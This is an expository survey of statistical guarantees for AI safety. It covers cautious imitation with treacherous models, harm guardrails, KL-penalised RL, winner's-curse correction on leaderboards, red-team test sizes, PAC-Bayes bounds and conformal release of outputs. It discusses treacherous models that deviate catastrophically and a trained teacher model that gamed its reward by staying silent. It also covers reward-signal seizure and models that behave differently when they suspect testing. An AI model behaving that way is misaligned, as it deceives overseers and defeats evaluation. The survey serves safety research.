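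Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked how many questions this would take. Suppose there are $N$ decisions and $N$ models of a person who always makes the same choice in a given situation. Only one model is correct. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophe. On each of the others, one wrong model gives the wrong answer and the rest give the right one. The models disagree on every decision, so the imitator has to ask about all $N$, and the number of questions grows in proportion to $1/w$. Christiano thought $w$ was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a realistic model of a person.

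Cohen replied that this case arises only after the models that are easy to rule out are gone. Most wrong models would fail on ordinary observations, and if each answer removes at least half of them, the number of questions grows with the logarithm of $1/w$. At Christiano's figure, halving would still take 100 trillion questions, so each answer would have to remove far more than half to make the number practical. Cohen argued that once only treacherous models and the true one are left, the number of further questions depends on the ratio of their weights.

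Vanessa Kosoy, the co-developer of infra-Bayesianism, sketched a bound of this kind for a simplified case with two actions and deterministic models. Let the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most $\varepsilon$, and the true model at least $\delta$. A system that follows the heavier side when its lead exceeds $\varepsilon$, and otherwise usually asks, needs on the order of

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

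questions. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.0001$, this is about 20.

The disagreement then moved to the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. Christiano would not be surprised if an honest model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the ratio would be about $10^{30}$. Cohen expected the honest model to be shorter, because a treacherous model must compute what the person would do and also when to deviate. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own subroutines, since a short program can generate a long one and run it. Nobody has measured these lengths, and the debate did not settle the point.

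Another objection was that the true model may not be among the top ones. In a second discussion, started by *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, abramdemski (2021) imagined an imitator learning to predict a woman called Sally. None of the top models gets everything about her right. An honest model happens to predict her taste in flowers correctly, and a treacherous one her taste in butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important in her life, the honest model loses weight and may drop out of the top models. The remaining models could then all be treacherous and agree on a harmful action.

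Cohen pointed out that the theorem keeps the true model in the set at every step, not just on average. He also argued that realizability is more plausible for an imitator than for an agent that must model a world containing itself, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. He agreed that no real computer could consider every model simpler than a human brain. But the theorem does not apply to Sally's case, which assumes that no exact model of her is on the list. Several imperfect models could keep replacing one another as the top-ranked model, and none would be certain to stay in the set.

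A set that contains a good model may have to be huge, and running 100 neural networks takes about 100 times as much compute as running one. Cohen argued that an ideal search for the single best model has to compare many candidates anyway, so it could keep the runners-up with no extra compute. But abramdemski replied that neural network training doesn't search this way, because it adjusts one model step by step. Evan Hubinger added that networks trained by the same process tend to behave alike. Their agreement may then reflect their shared training. Cohen answered that the algorithm at least reduces the problem to the clearer one of extracting a sufficiently varied set of models from a neural network.

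Another concern was that a treacherous model can trigger a question at a bad moment by disagreeing, perhaps just as a self-driving car has to swerve. Cohen replied that each such model has only one chance to do this, since the demonstrator's answer would show it to be wrong and remove it. The system could also look a few steps ahead and warn the driver early, though this would cause some false alarms.

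Finally, an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator, so developers who want a more capable system have a reason to build something else. Cohen fully accepted this. One possible remedy is to have many copies of the imitator work on parts of a problem, then train a new imitator on their combined work. Cohen thought the guarantee would carry over from each round to the next, but that the error bound would grow.

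### A guardrail built from cautious theories

The agreement rule can also check actions that another agent proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) suggests a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm from each proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The agent proposing the actions can be more capable than any person.

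The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each with a posterior weight. Bengio and colleagues compare the list to a committee in which every member's theory fits the evidence and one unknown member is right. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh the correct member. But the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's.

If the guardrail used the highest harm estimate from any conceivable theory, it would block every action, so it has to exclude implausible theories. In the first of two methods that Bengio and colleagues consider, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated harm, then uses that theory's harm estimate.

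| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.040 |
| C | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The weighted average of the three estimates is about 7%, so a guardrail that averages them and blocks actions above 10% would allow this one. The cautious search picks theory B, estimates the probability of harm at 50% and blocks the action. If theory C is true, even 50% is too low. The theorem guarantees that, with independent observations from a fixed distribution, the estimate will eventually be at least as high as the true probability, but it doesn't specify how many observations that takes.

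The second method works when the agent's own actions affect the data. It keeps theories by the same rule as the imitator and takes the highest estimate among them:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true theory}) \;\le\; \max_{\text{kept theories } i} P(\text{harm} \mid i).$$

If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, this holds for all actions at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the table, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 drops theory C and gives an estimate of 50%, while an $\alpha$ of 0.01 keeps it and gives 100%. Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so whoever sets $\alpha$ has to guess how small to make it.

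Both results require the true theory to be on the list with a positive prior weight. They also require a usable definition of harm and exact posteriors, which are infeasible to compute for realistic theories. The definition can be wrong in a way that no one can detect from the data. For example, one theory might predict when harm occurs and another when a sensor records it, and their predictions are identical as long as the sensor works. With a small enough $\alpha$, the second method keeps both theories. If the theory that predicts actual harm also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

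Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features pay. An arm's reward is the number of its paying features plus random noise. If the reward is above a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so an agent that seeks high rewards also raises the risk of an explosion. Each game lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

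There are 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to zero, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so few games ended in an explosion but the agent earned little. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates, sometimes a little better and sometimes a little worse. The second guardrail therefore had no clear advantage in this game at the settings where the agent could still earn a lot.

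At larger values of $\alpha$, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates were usually too low. The high overall success rate came from safer actions, where an overestimate matters less.

The bound applies to one action at a time, so small risks can add up. If every action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion and the guardrail allows them all, a 25-turn game has about a 93% chance of ending in an explosion. The bound also doesn't limit excess caution. A simple theory that fits all the data so far can still predict harm from a harmless action, and nobody has shown how to bound the value lost by blocking such actions.

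### Staying close to an average of models

Developers of language models commonly limit what training can do by tying the model to an imitator. They first train a base model to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, which is the average of

$$\ln\frac{\text{probability under the new policy}}{\text{probability under the base model}}$$

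over the new policy's own behaviour. If people would almost never do something terrible, a policy close to people would almost never do it either. But the base model is only an estimate of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that closeness to the estimate may provide little protection when the estimate is a Bayesian average of many models.

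Suppose an assistant is in a situation unlike any in its data. The true model of the demonstrator gives lying a probability of 0. Another model, with a posterior weight of 0.001, fits the past data equally well but predicts that the demonstrator would always lie in this situation. The posterior-weighted average of the two gives lying a probability of 0.001. A policy that always lies has a KL divergence from this average of $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural).

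After the first lie, the average puts all its weight on the lying model, because the true model assigned probability 0 to what just happened. Further lies add no penalty, so the total stays at 6.9 nats, even though the policy's divergence from the true demonstrator is infinite. The imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda would use the lower of the two models' probabilities for lying, which is 0, and would ask the demonstrator instead of lying.

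The main theorem generalises this example to an ideal predictor whose list contains every computable model, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. The argument is as follows:

1. Choose a simple event that has never happened. For every model on the list, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until the event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
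2. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$. This is enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for the policy, so the twin's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
3. The event has never happened, so the data cannot distinguish the twin from the original, and the ratio of their weights has not changed.
4. When the event happens, the average therefore gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of about $2^{-\Delta}$ or more. Switching to that policy costs at most about $\Delta$ bits, or $0.69\Delta$ nats.

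If $\Delta$ is 30, the whole switch uses about 21 nats, even if the human demonstrators would never behave that way. More training data hardly helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The theorem matters for safety only if the highest rewards come from bad behaviour, as when an agent seizes control of its own reward signal.

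Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an old open language model. The model played a teacher talking to a student, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. Another program scored how positive the student's replies were, and that score was the teacher's reward. Instead of the usual penalty, the researchers set a strict budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

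The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After that, the base model predicted more silence, so staying quiet used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the unmodified model's teaching above the 10-nat model's in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat model's in 89%.

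A budget of 10 nats allows a policy to always do something that the base model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep responding to a student with silence. If they are right, the trained model was further from real teachers than from the base model, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment tests only part of the argument. Silence is a simple behaviour, but the theorem concerns policies that are simple to describe because they maximise reward, and Mixtral was far too weak to search for those.

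The paper's remedy is to measure closeness to the cautious imitator instead of the average. Let $\nu$ be the lowest probability that any kept model gives and $\mu$ the true demonstrator's probability. If the true model is in the set, $\nu \le \mu$ for every action, so for any policy $\pi$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

A policy within 10 nats of $\nu$ is therefore within 10 nats of the real demonstrator. The optimiser may still improve on the demonstrator within that limit, which partly answers the objection that imitation limits capability. But if the models disagree too much, no policy is close to $\nu$, and the system has to stop and ask. Nobody knows how to compute $\nu$ for a realistic list of models. Where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend a handful of trained networks as a substitute without a strong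 argument that they cover all the relevant possibilities.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related but more practical method, which combines a few existing generative models. Its algorithm either returns an output or abstains, and it needs only to draw samples from the models and compute the probability that each gives to an output. Suppose three image generators produce a certain harmful picture with probabilities of 0, 0 and 0.9. Choosing a generator at random produces the picture 30% of the time, while the median of the three probabilities is 0. Kalai and colleagues use the median to motivate their method, and they prove that its risk is competitive with that of the safest models, even though nobody knows which ones those are. The algorithm mostly abstains unless the safe models overlap, meaning that they give reasonable probability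 to some of the same outputs.

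## Certifying the model that was chosen

Planning for the worst case and waiting for agreement both use the whole certified set. Most developers want to deploy one model and need a certificate for it. They may already have a certificate for every candidate, but a certificate that was valid before the choice can fail after it.

### The winner's interval

Suppose a team tests 20 equally good models, computes a 95% confidence interval for each model's true score, and deploys the model with the highest test score. If the test results are independent, that model's interval contains its true score only about 60% of the time. An interval lies entirely above the true score when luck raises the test score by more than 1.96 standard errors, which happens to any one model with probability 2.5%. The top scorer is the luckiest of the 20, so its interval contains its true score only if luck raised none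 of the 20 scores by that much, which has probability $0.975^{20}$, or about 0.60.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated it with 90% intervals. When the candidates did not differ, the winner's interval contained the true value in 0.85% of the simulated datasets. Coverage rose to 78% with moderate differences and 89% with large ones. When one candidate is far ahead, it wins regardless of the noise, so selecting it introduces almost no bias.

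One remedy is to widen every interval so that all of them are likely to be correct at once. For 20 models, the Bonferroni correction extends each interval 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96. All 20 intervals then contain their models' true values with probability at least 95%, so the deployed model's interval is correct with at least that probability, however the team chose the model.

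The team can use a narrower interval if its choice of model depends less on chance variation in the test scores. Zrnic and Jordan (2022), in *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability*, add random noise to the scores and choose the model with the highest result. With one setting of their method, an interval of 2.61 standard errors is enough for 20 models. But the noise at that setting averages more than six standard errors, so the choice is close to random unless one model has a very large lead.

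Even a valid correction can fall short of its target when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case with one good candidate and many worthless ones, again with a 90% target. The Bonferroni interval for the winner was right 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when a worthless candidate won. A team that deployed the wrong candidate would therefore be more likely to misjudge how good it was. Neufeld and colleagues argue for conditional coverage, which requires the interval to be right 90% of the time for each possible winner separately, though they accept that this can make intervals too wide to be useful.

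The winner's curse affects public leaderboards. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied the results of 173 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew a smaller sample of tasks, ranked the models again and measured how much the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling this excess, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 percentage points too high, which lowers it to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points.

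The correction applies to whichever model ranks first on the leaderboard, not to a particular model, so it is right only on average. To check it, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half the tasks and scored them again on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They also found that 13 of the 173 models on SWE-bench Verified were too close to separate at the top. A buyer who wants the best model therefore still has to choose among those 13.

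In at least one classical problem, a rule for choosing from such a set has its own guarantee. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) describes sets of models that the data cannot distinguish from the best. When the task is to find which variables belong in a linear regression, picking the simplest model in the set can identify the right one as the data grow, even though ordinary cross-validation fails to.

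Prediction sets lose coverage in the same way. Suppose each of 20 methods returns the empty set with probability 10% and the set of all outcomes otherwise, independently of the others. Each method has 90% coverage, but a user who always takes the smallest of the 20 sets gets an empty one 88% of the time, so coverage falls to 12%. Real methods are less extreme, but Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, note that choosing the smallest set can invalidate the guarantee, and they restore it with a stability correction. *Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) offers a simpler repair. It chooses a method on one part of the data and recomputes that method's set on another, which leaves less data for each step.

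### Testing the chosen model on fresh trials

The same idea works for a deployed model if the team chooses it first and then tests it on data that had no influence on the choice. A model with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. This probability is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$, so if the model passes every trial, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about $3/n$. With 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.30%, or 0.47% if the model fails once.

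This bound is not valid if the same trials were also used to choose the model. Suppose a team has 100 models, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%, and deploys one that passes all 1,000 trials. Each model has a 0.7% chance of passing. If the models fail independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them passes, in which case the team would report a false bound of 0.30%.

The correct bound allows for all $K$ candidates. It is the finite-class bound for version spaces, with $K$ in place of the size of the class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the failure rate $p$ of any model that passes every trial satisfies

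$$p \;\le\; \frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{n}.$$

For $K=100$, $n=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 0.76%. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching 1.68% for a million. But $K$ must count every model the team might have deployed, including the prompts and training checkpoints it tried and threw away, and the team must fix the list before the trials.

Alternatively, the team could choose a model using 500 of the trials and certify it using the other 500. If the chosen model passes all of the second 500, the bound is 0.60%, which is better than 0.76%, but the team has chosen the model with half as much evidence.

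### How much a clean test proves

Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful outputs would produce none during a test. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

| True rate of harmful outputs | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
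|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A clean result on AdvBench is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%, so Kaur does not dismiss benchmarks as worthless. But the same result is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, which may still be far too high for a model with millions of users.

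These figures are valid only if the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many variations on one template. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. It also matters whether the rate is measured per prompt or per response. Anthropic reported that Claude 2, one of its early models, gave a worrying response to four of 328 test prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt. Users receive individual responses, so they would care about the rate per response, and Kaur points out that nobody can calculate that rate from the published numbers.

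A skilled attempt to break a model can provide far more evidence of its safety than a long list of prompts. Suppose a red team, people paid to make the model misbehave, would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them if an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. A red team that succeeds against almost every model, safe or not, provides little evidence when it fails. To know the success rates, a laboratory would have to try the team on models already known to be unsafe, and few laboratories report doing so.

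The bound also applies only to failures that the testers notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before trusting a report that there were none. If an automatic judge misses half of a model's failures, the upper bound on the model's failure rate after 1,000 trials with no detected failures rises from 0.30% to 0.60%.

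### The trials must resemble deployment

As with version spaces, these bounds apply only to the distribution that supplied the trials. Without an assumption linking that distribution to deployment, a perfect test result gives no upper bound on the failure rate in deployment. If no kind of input is more than 50 times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, a 0.30% bound from the test becomes a 15% bound in deployment.

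Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This shows only that the benchmark prompts do not represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attackers' requests, but there is no large public collection of such requests for comparison.

A capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, so the result can mislead even when the inputs look right. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes measuring this change in behaviour directly, by giving a model the same task in a context that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) observes that a model's suspicion that it is being tested need not invalidate the test if the same tasks would make it equally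 suspicious in deployment. But many of the dangerous tasks that testers care about do not yet occur in deployment.

Building tests from realistic traffic helps. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed signs of test awareness, using three methods. In simulated deployments, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, much closer than in traditional tests. The remaining gap matters most for a model that would misbehave only when sure that nobody was testing it.

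### PAC-Bayes bounds certify an average

Developers can sometimes get a certificate from the training data itself. PAC-Bayes theory starts with a prior $P$, which spreads weight over the models before anyone sees the data. Training then moves the weight towards models that do well, which gives the posterior $Q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds for every posterior at once:

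$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big) \;\le\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt m/\delta)}{m}.$$

Here $\hat R(Q)$ is the posterior's average error on $m$ training examples and $R(Q)$ is its average error on new cases. The small kl on the left is the KL divergence between two coins whose probabilities of heads are $\hat R(Q)$ and $R(Q)$.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to a million models, and the posterior gives equal weight to 100 that fit 10,000 examples perfectly. The KL term is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2, so with 95% confidence their average error is at most 0.175%. One of the 100 could still have an error of 17.5% if the others made no errors.

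A system that draws a new model for every input has the average error, but one that draws a single model and keeps it has a 1% chance of keeping the model that always fails. Some selection rules would pick that model every time. Leblanc and Germain (2025) add in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization* that random predictions are unacceptable in many applications. For example, a patient with suspected breast cancer should get one consistent diagnosis.

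In the example with a million models, a single model can be certified by putting all the posterior's weight on it. The KL term then rises to $\ln 1{,}000{,}000$, or 13.8, but the bound rises only from 0.175% to 0.22%. This does not work for neural networks, because their parameters vary continuously. A prior spread over a continuous range assigns zero probability to any exact setting of the parameters, so the KL term for a single network is infinite.

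"Disintegrated" bounds avoid this problem for a model drawn at random from the posterior. *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026) restates a general version by Rivasplata and colleagues, which replaces the KL term with the logarithm of the drawn model's posterior weight divided by its prior weight. In the example this ratio is 10,000 for each of the 100 models, so the drawn model's bound is again 0.175%. But the 5% chance of error now covers the draw as well as the data, so on average up to five of the 100 models could exceed the bound. A developer who inspects all 100 and picks a favourite may pick one of those.

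For a model that someone chose, Leblanc and Germain start from an exact identity. Let $a$ be the posterior's average error on inputs that the chosen model $h$ gets right, and $b$ its average error on inputs that $h$ gets wrong. Then

$$R(h) = \frac{R(Q)-a}{b-a}.$$

If $h$ is one of 100 equally weighted models, $b$ can be as low as 1/100, since $h$ may be the only one that is wrong. The error of $h$ can then be 100 times the average, as with the model that always fails. A weighted majority vote is wrong only when models with at least half the weight are wrong, so $b$ is at least 1/2 and the vote's error is at most twice the average. If the average error is 1%, the vote is wrong at most 2% of the time.

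Estimating $a$ and $b$ from the data can give tighter results, but the estimates are valid only for a model fixed before anyone saw the data. To certify a model chosen afterwards, Leblanc and Germain need limits on $a$ and $b$ that hold with certainty, and they derive these for votes. In their experiments, the resulting certificates were up to twice as tight as those from earlier methods. The certified models were sometimes less accurate, because training for a good certificate differs from training for accuracy.

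Running a vote of many networks also takes a lot of computation. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) instead studies the single network whose parameters are the posterior's average, and relates that network's loss to the average loss of the networks in the posterior. This approach suits loss functions that change smoothly.

### Releasing only the outputs that pass

A developer can also leave the model as it is and certify which of its outputs to release. This is the approach of Conformal Alignment, which Gui and colleagues proposed in place of lists of candidate answers. The model produces one output per prompt, and the method decides which outputs people can use without further checks. It needs some prompts with reference answers, so that each of the model's outputs on them can be marked acceptable or not. It then works as follows:

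1. Split these prompts into a training part and a calibration part.
2. On the training part, fit an alignment predictor, which estimates from various clues whether an output is acceptable.
3. Compute the predictor's score for every calibration output and every new output.
4. For each new output, count the unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high. Add 1, and divide by the number of calibration outputs plus 1. The result is the conformal p-value.
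5. Sort the p-values of the $m$ new outputs. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and release the $k$ outputs with the smallest p-values.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to test many hypotheses at once. If the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases and no scores tie, the method controls the false discovery rate:

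$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{unacceptable outputs released}}{\max(\text{outputs released},\,1)}\right] \le \alpha.$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs, 100 new outputs and a target of 10%. If four unacceptable calibration outputs score at least as high as a new output, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the 40th smallest p-value is 0.04 and no larger $k$ qualifies, the system releases 40 outputs. The reason this works is that a new output is both unacceptable and has a p-value of 0.04 or less with probability at most 4%. Among 100 outputs, about four at most should be bad ones that pass, and four is 10% of 40. (The full proof also has to deal with the fact that the cut-off depends on the data.)

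Gui and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions with two older language models. The alignment predictor was a logistic regression whose inputs included the model's confidence in its answer and the similarity among 20 answers to the same question. In each of 500 runs, the method selected from 500 new answers. The false discovery rate stayed within the target throughout. With a 5% target, the method released about half of LLaMA-2-13B-chat's acceptable answers and almost none of OPT-13B's. OPT-13B was wrong about half the time, so it had fewer acceptable answers to find, and they were harder to tell from the unacceptable ones.

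A simpler filter released an answer only if the model's stated probability of being right met a cut-off matched to the error target, such as at least 95% for a 5% target. Its error rate exceeded the targets because the models were overconfident, and it still found fewer of the acceptable answers than Conformal Alignment did.

The other test used chest X-ray reports from a model that Gui and colleagues had fine-tuned. The method again met its targets, though it released a smaller share of the acceptable reports. About 500 reference cases were enough. A report counted as acceptable if at least 12 of 14 automatically extracted findings matched those in a radiologist's report, so a released report could be wrong about two findings and still count as acceptable. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that this automatic score can disagree with human judgement.

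The guarantee limits the share of released outputs that are bad but does not certify any individual output. With a 10% target, a doctor who receives 40 reports should expect up to four bad ones, with no indication of which they are. All of the bad reports could concern patients with the same rare disease, just as certificates that average over actions can fail for all the operations.

The share is also an average over batches, and a batch with no releases counts as having no errors. A system could release nothing in nine batches out of ten, release only bad outputs in the tenth, and still have a false discovery rate of 10%. *COIN* (2025), a method for question answering, gives a stronger guarantee that, with a stated confidence, the true error rate among released answers is below the target. It tries different cut-offs for the model's uncertainty and computes an upper confidence bound on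 the error rate for each. If 200 calibration answers pass a cut-off and 10 of them are wrong, the observed error rate is 5% but the 95% upper bound is about 8%, so that cut-off would meet a 10% target but not a 5% one.

### Possibly feasible and certified feasible

When several models remain after a test, some may be good and others may remain only because there is too little evidence against them. *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (Li and Zhu, September 2026) presents a method that distinguishes these cases. The candidates are forecasting systems that issue a prediction band at each step. A system is feasible if its probability of missing the outcome, averaged over all steps so far, is no higher than a set tolerance. Among feasible systems, the user wants the one with the narrowest bands.

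For every system, the method computes a confidence interval for this average miss rate. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, they all contain their systems' average miss rates at all times, so the user can check them every day and stop whenever the results look good. A system is possibly feasible if some part of its interval is within the tolerance, and certified feasible if all of it is. The table shows four invented systems with a tolerance of 10%.

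| System | Interval for the miss rate | Band width | Possibly feasible | Certified feasible | Possibly the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% to 14% | 3 | No | No | No |
| B | 8% to 12% | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 6% to 9% | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| D | 3% to 6% | 7 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column contains every system that could still be the narrowest feasible one. It includes B, because B might be feasible, and excludes D, which is certainly feasible but has wider bands than C, which is also certainly feasible. This set is guaranteed to contain the best system, but a team that deployed the narrowest system in it would choose B, which may be unacceptable. Li and Zhu warn against that kind of choice, because failing to show that a system is infeasible is no evidence that it is feasible.

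With probability at least $1-\delta$, every system in the certified set is feasible, so a team can pick C for its narrow bands without weakening the certificate. The certificate covers only the record so far, and C may start to miss more often if conditions change.

Some acceptable systems cannot be reliably certified. Suppose the tolerance is a 10% miss rate and a system's true rate is exactly 10%. The system is acceptable, but one with a very slightly higher miss rate would produce almost the same data. Li and Zhu prove that a rule with at most a 5% chance of ever certifying an unacceptable system also has at most a 5% chance of ever certifying this one, however long it runs. For systems below 10%, the data required grow with the inverse square of the margin, so a system at 9% needs roughly four times as many observations as one at 8%. Li and Zhu propose building systems for a 10% miss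 rate and setting the tolerance at, say, 12%. This resembles Bechhofer's indifference zone, which also sets aside differences too small to detect.

### A proof that an aligned policy exists

The methods so far test existing models. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, ask whether an acceptable policy must exist. Their agent repeatedly makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. Every person has a utility for each state of society, and a formula combines these utilities into a measure of social welfare. A policy's value $W^\pi(s)$ is the expected total welfare from state $s$ onwards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

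A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any state, its value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with probability at least $1-\delta$. The theorem says that such a policy exists, and that a computer could run it, if there is a sufficiently accurate world model $\hat p$. For every state and action, the model's prediction of the next state must satisfy

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p) \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4}{8\,\Delta W^2},$$

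where $p$ is the true distribution and $\Delta W$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible values.

This condition is severe. Suppose welfare at each step is between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, so values run from 0 to 10. To guarantee a policy within 1 point of the best, the divergence must be below about $1.25\times10^{-7}$. If an action's true chance of causing a recession is 50%, the model's estimate must be between about 49.975% and 50.025%. Estimating one probability that precisely from experience would take around four million observations, and the condition applies to every action in every state. Berdoz and Wattenhofer note that nobody can measure a world model's accuracy exactly without knowing the true model.

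The proof avoids the gap between existence and choice because it is constructive: it describes a particular policy and shows that this policy meets the definition. For each available action, the policy samples possible next states from the world model, asks a sample of citizens how satisfied they would be in those states, and repeats the process from each sampled state to a fixed depth. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

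But running the policy would take far too much computation. With the numbers above, two actions and a perfect world model, the theorem's settings require looking 64 steps ahead with about 60 billion samples at each branch, or on the order of $10^{700}$ imagined states. "Computable" here means that the amount of computation does not depend on how many states the world has. The guarantee covers only this planning policy, not a neural network trained because the planner is impractical.

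The theorem also assumes that people's preferences never change and that they can judge an entire state of society when asked. It excludes the measure of welfare that depends only on the worst-off person, because a sample of citizens might easily omit that person.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer call the accuracy requirement unrealistic for most real settings, and offer a separate method for checking the actions of any black-box policy, such as one built on a language model. They use the same planning calculation to estimate the value of each action, and allow the action only if the estimate is at least

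$$\gamma\omega + U_{\max} + \alpha.$$

Here $\omega$ is the lowest acceptable future value, $U_{\max}$ is the most welfare that one step can bring, and $\alpha$ is a margin for errors in the world model and the sampling. An action cannot pass because of its immediate benefits alone, since the threshold allows for the largest possible benefit. The black-box policy then chooses among the actions that pass. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all of these actions lead to states with an expected future value of at least $\omega$ under the best policy from then on.

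This guarantee covers every permitted action, so it does not matter how the black-box policy chooses among them. It also holds for a world model of any accuracy, but a poor model makes $\alpha$ so large that no action passes. In the example, with $\omega$ set at 5 and unlimited sampling, no action can pass unless the model's estimate of a 50% chance is accurate to within about 2 percentage points. That is much easier to meet than 0.025 points, but still demanding for a model of an economy.

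"Safe" has a limited meaning here. The value $\omega$ is what the best possible policy could achieve after the action, and the deployed policy may do much worse. $\omega$ is also an expected value, so an action with a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 9 and a 10% chance of one worth 0 scores 8.1 and easily counts as safe. If no action counts as safe, the agent stops and somebody else has to govern.
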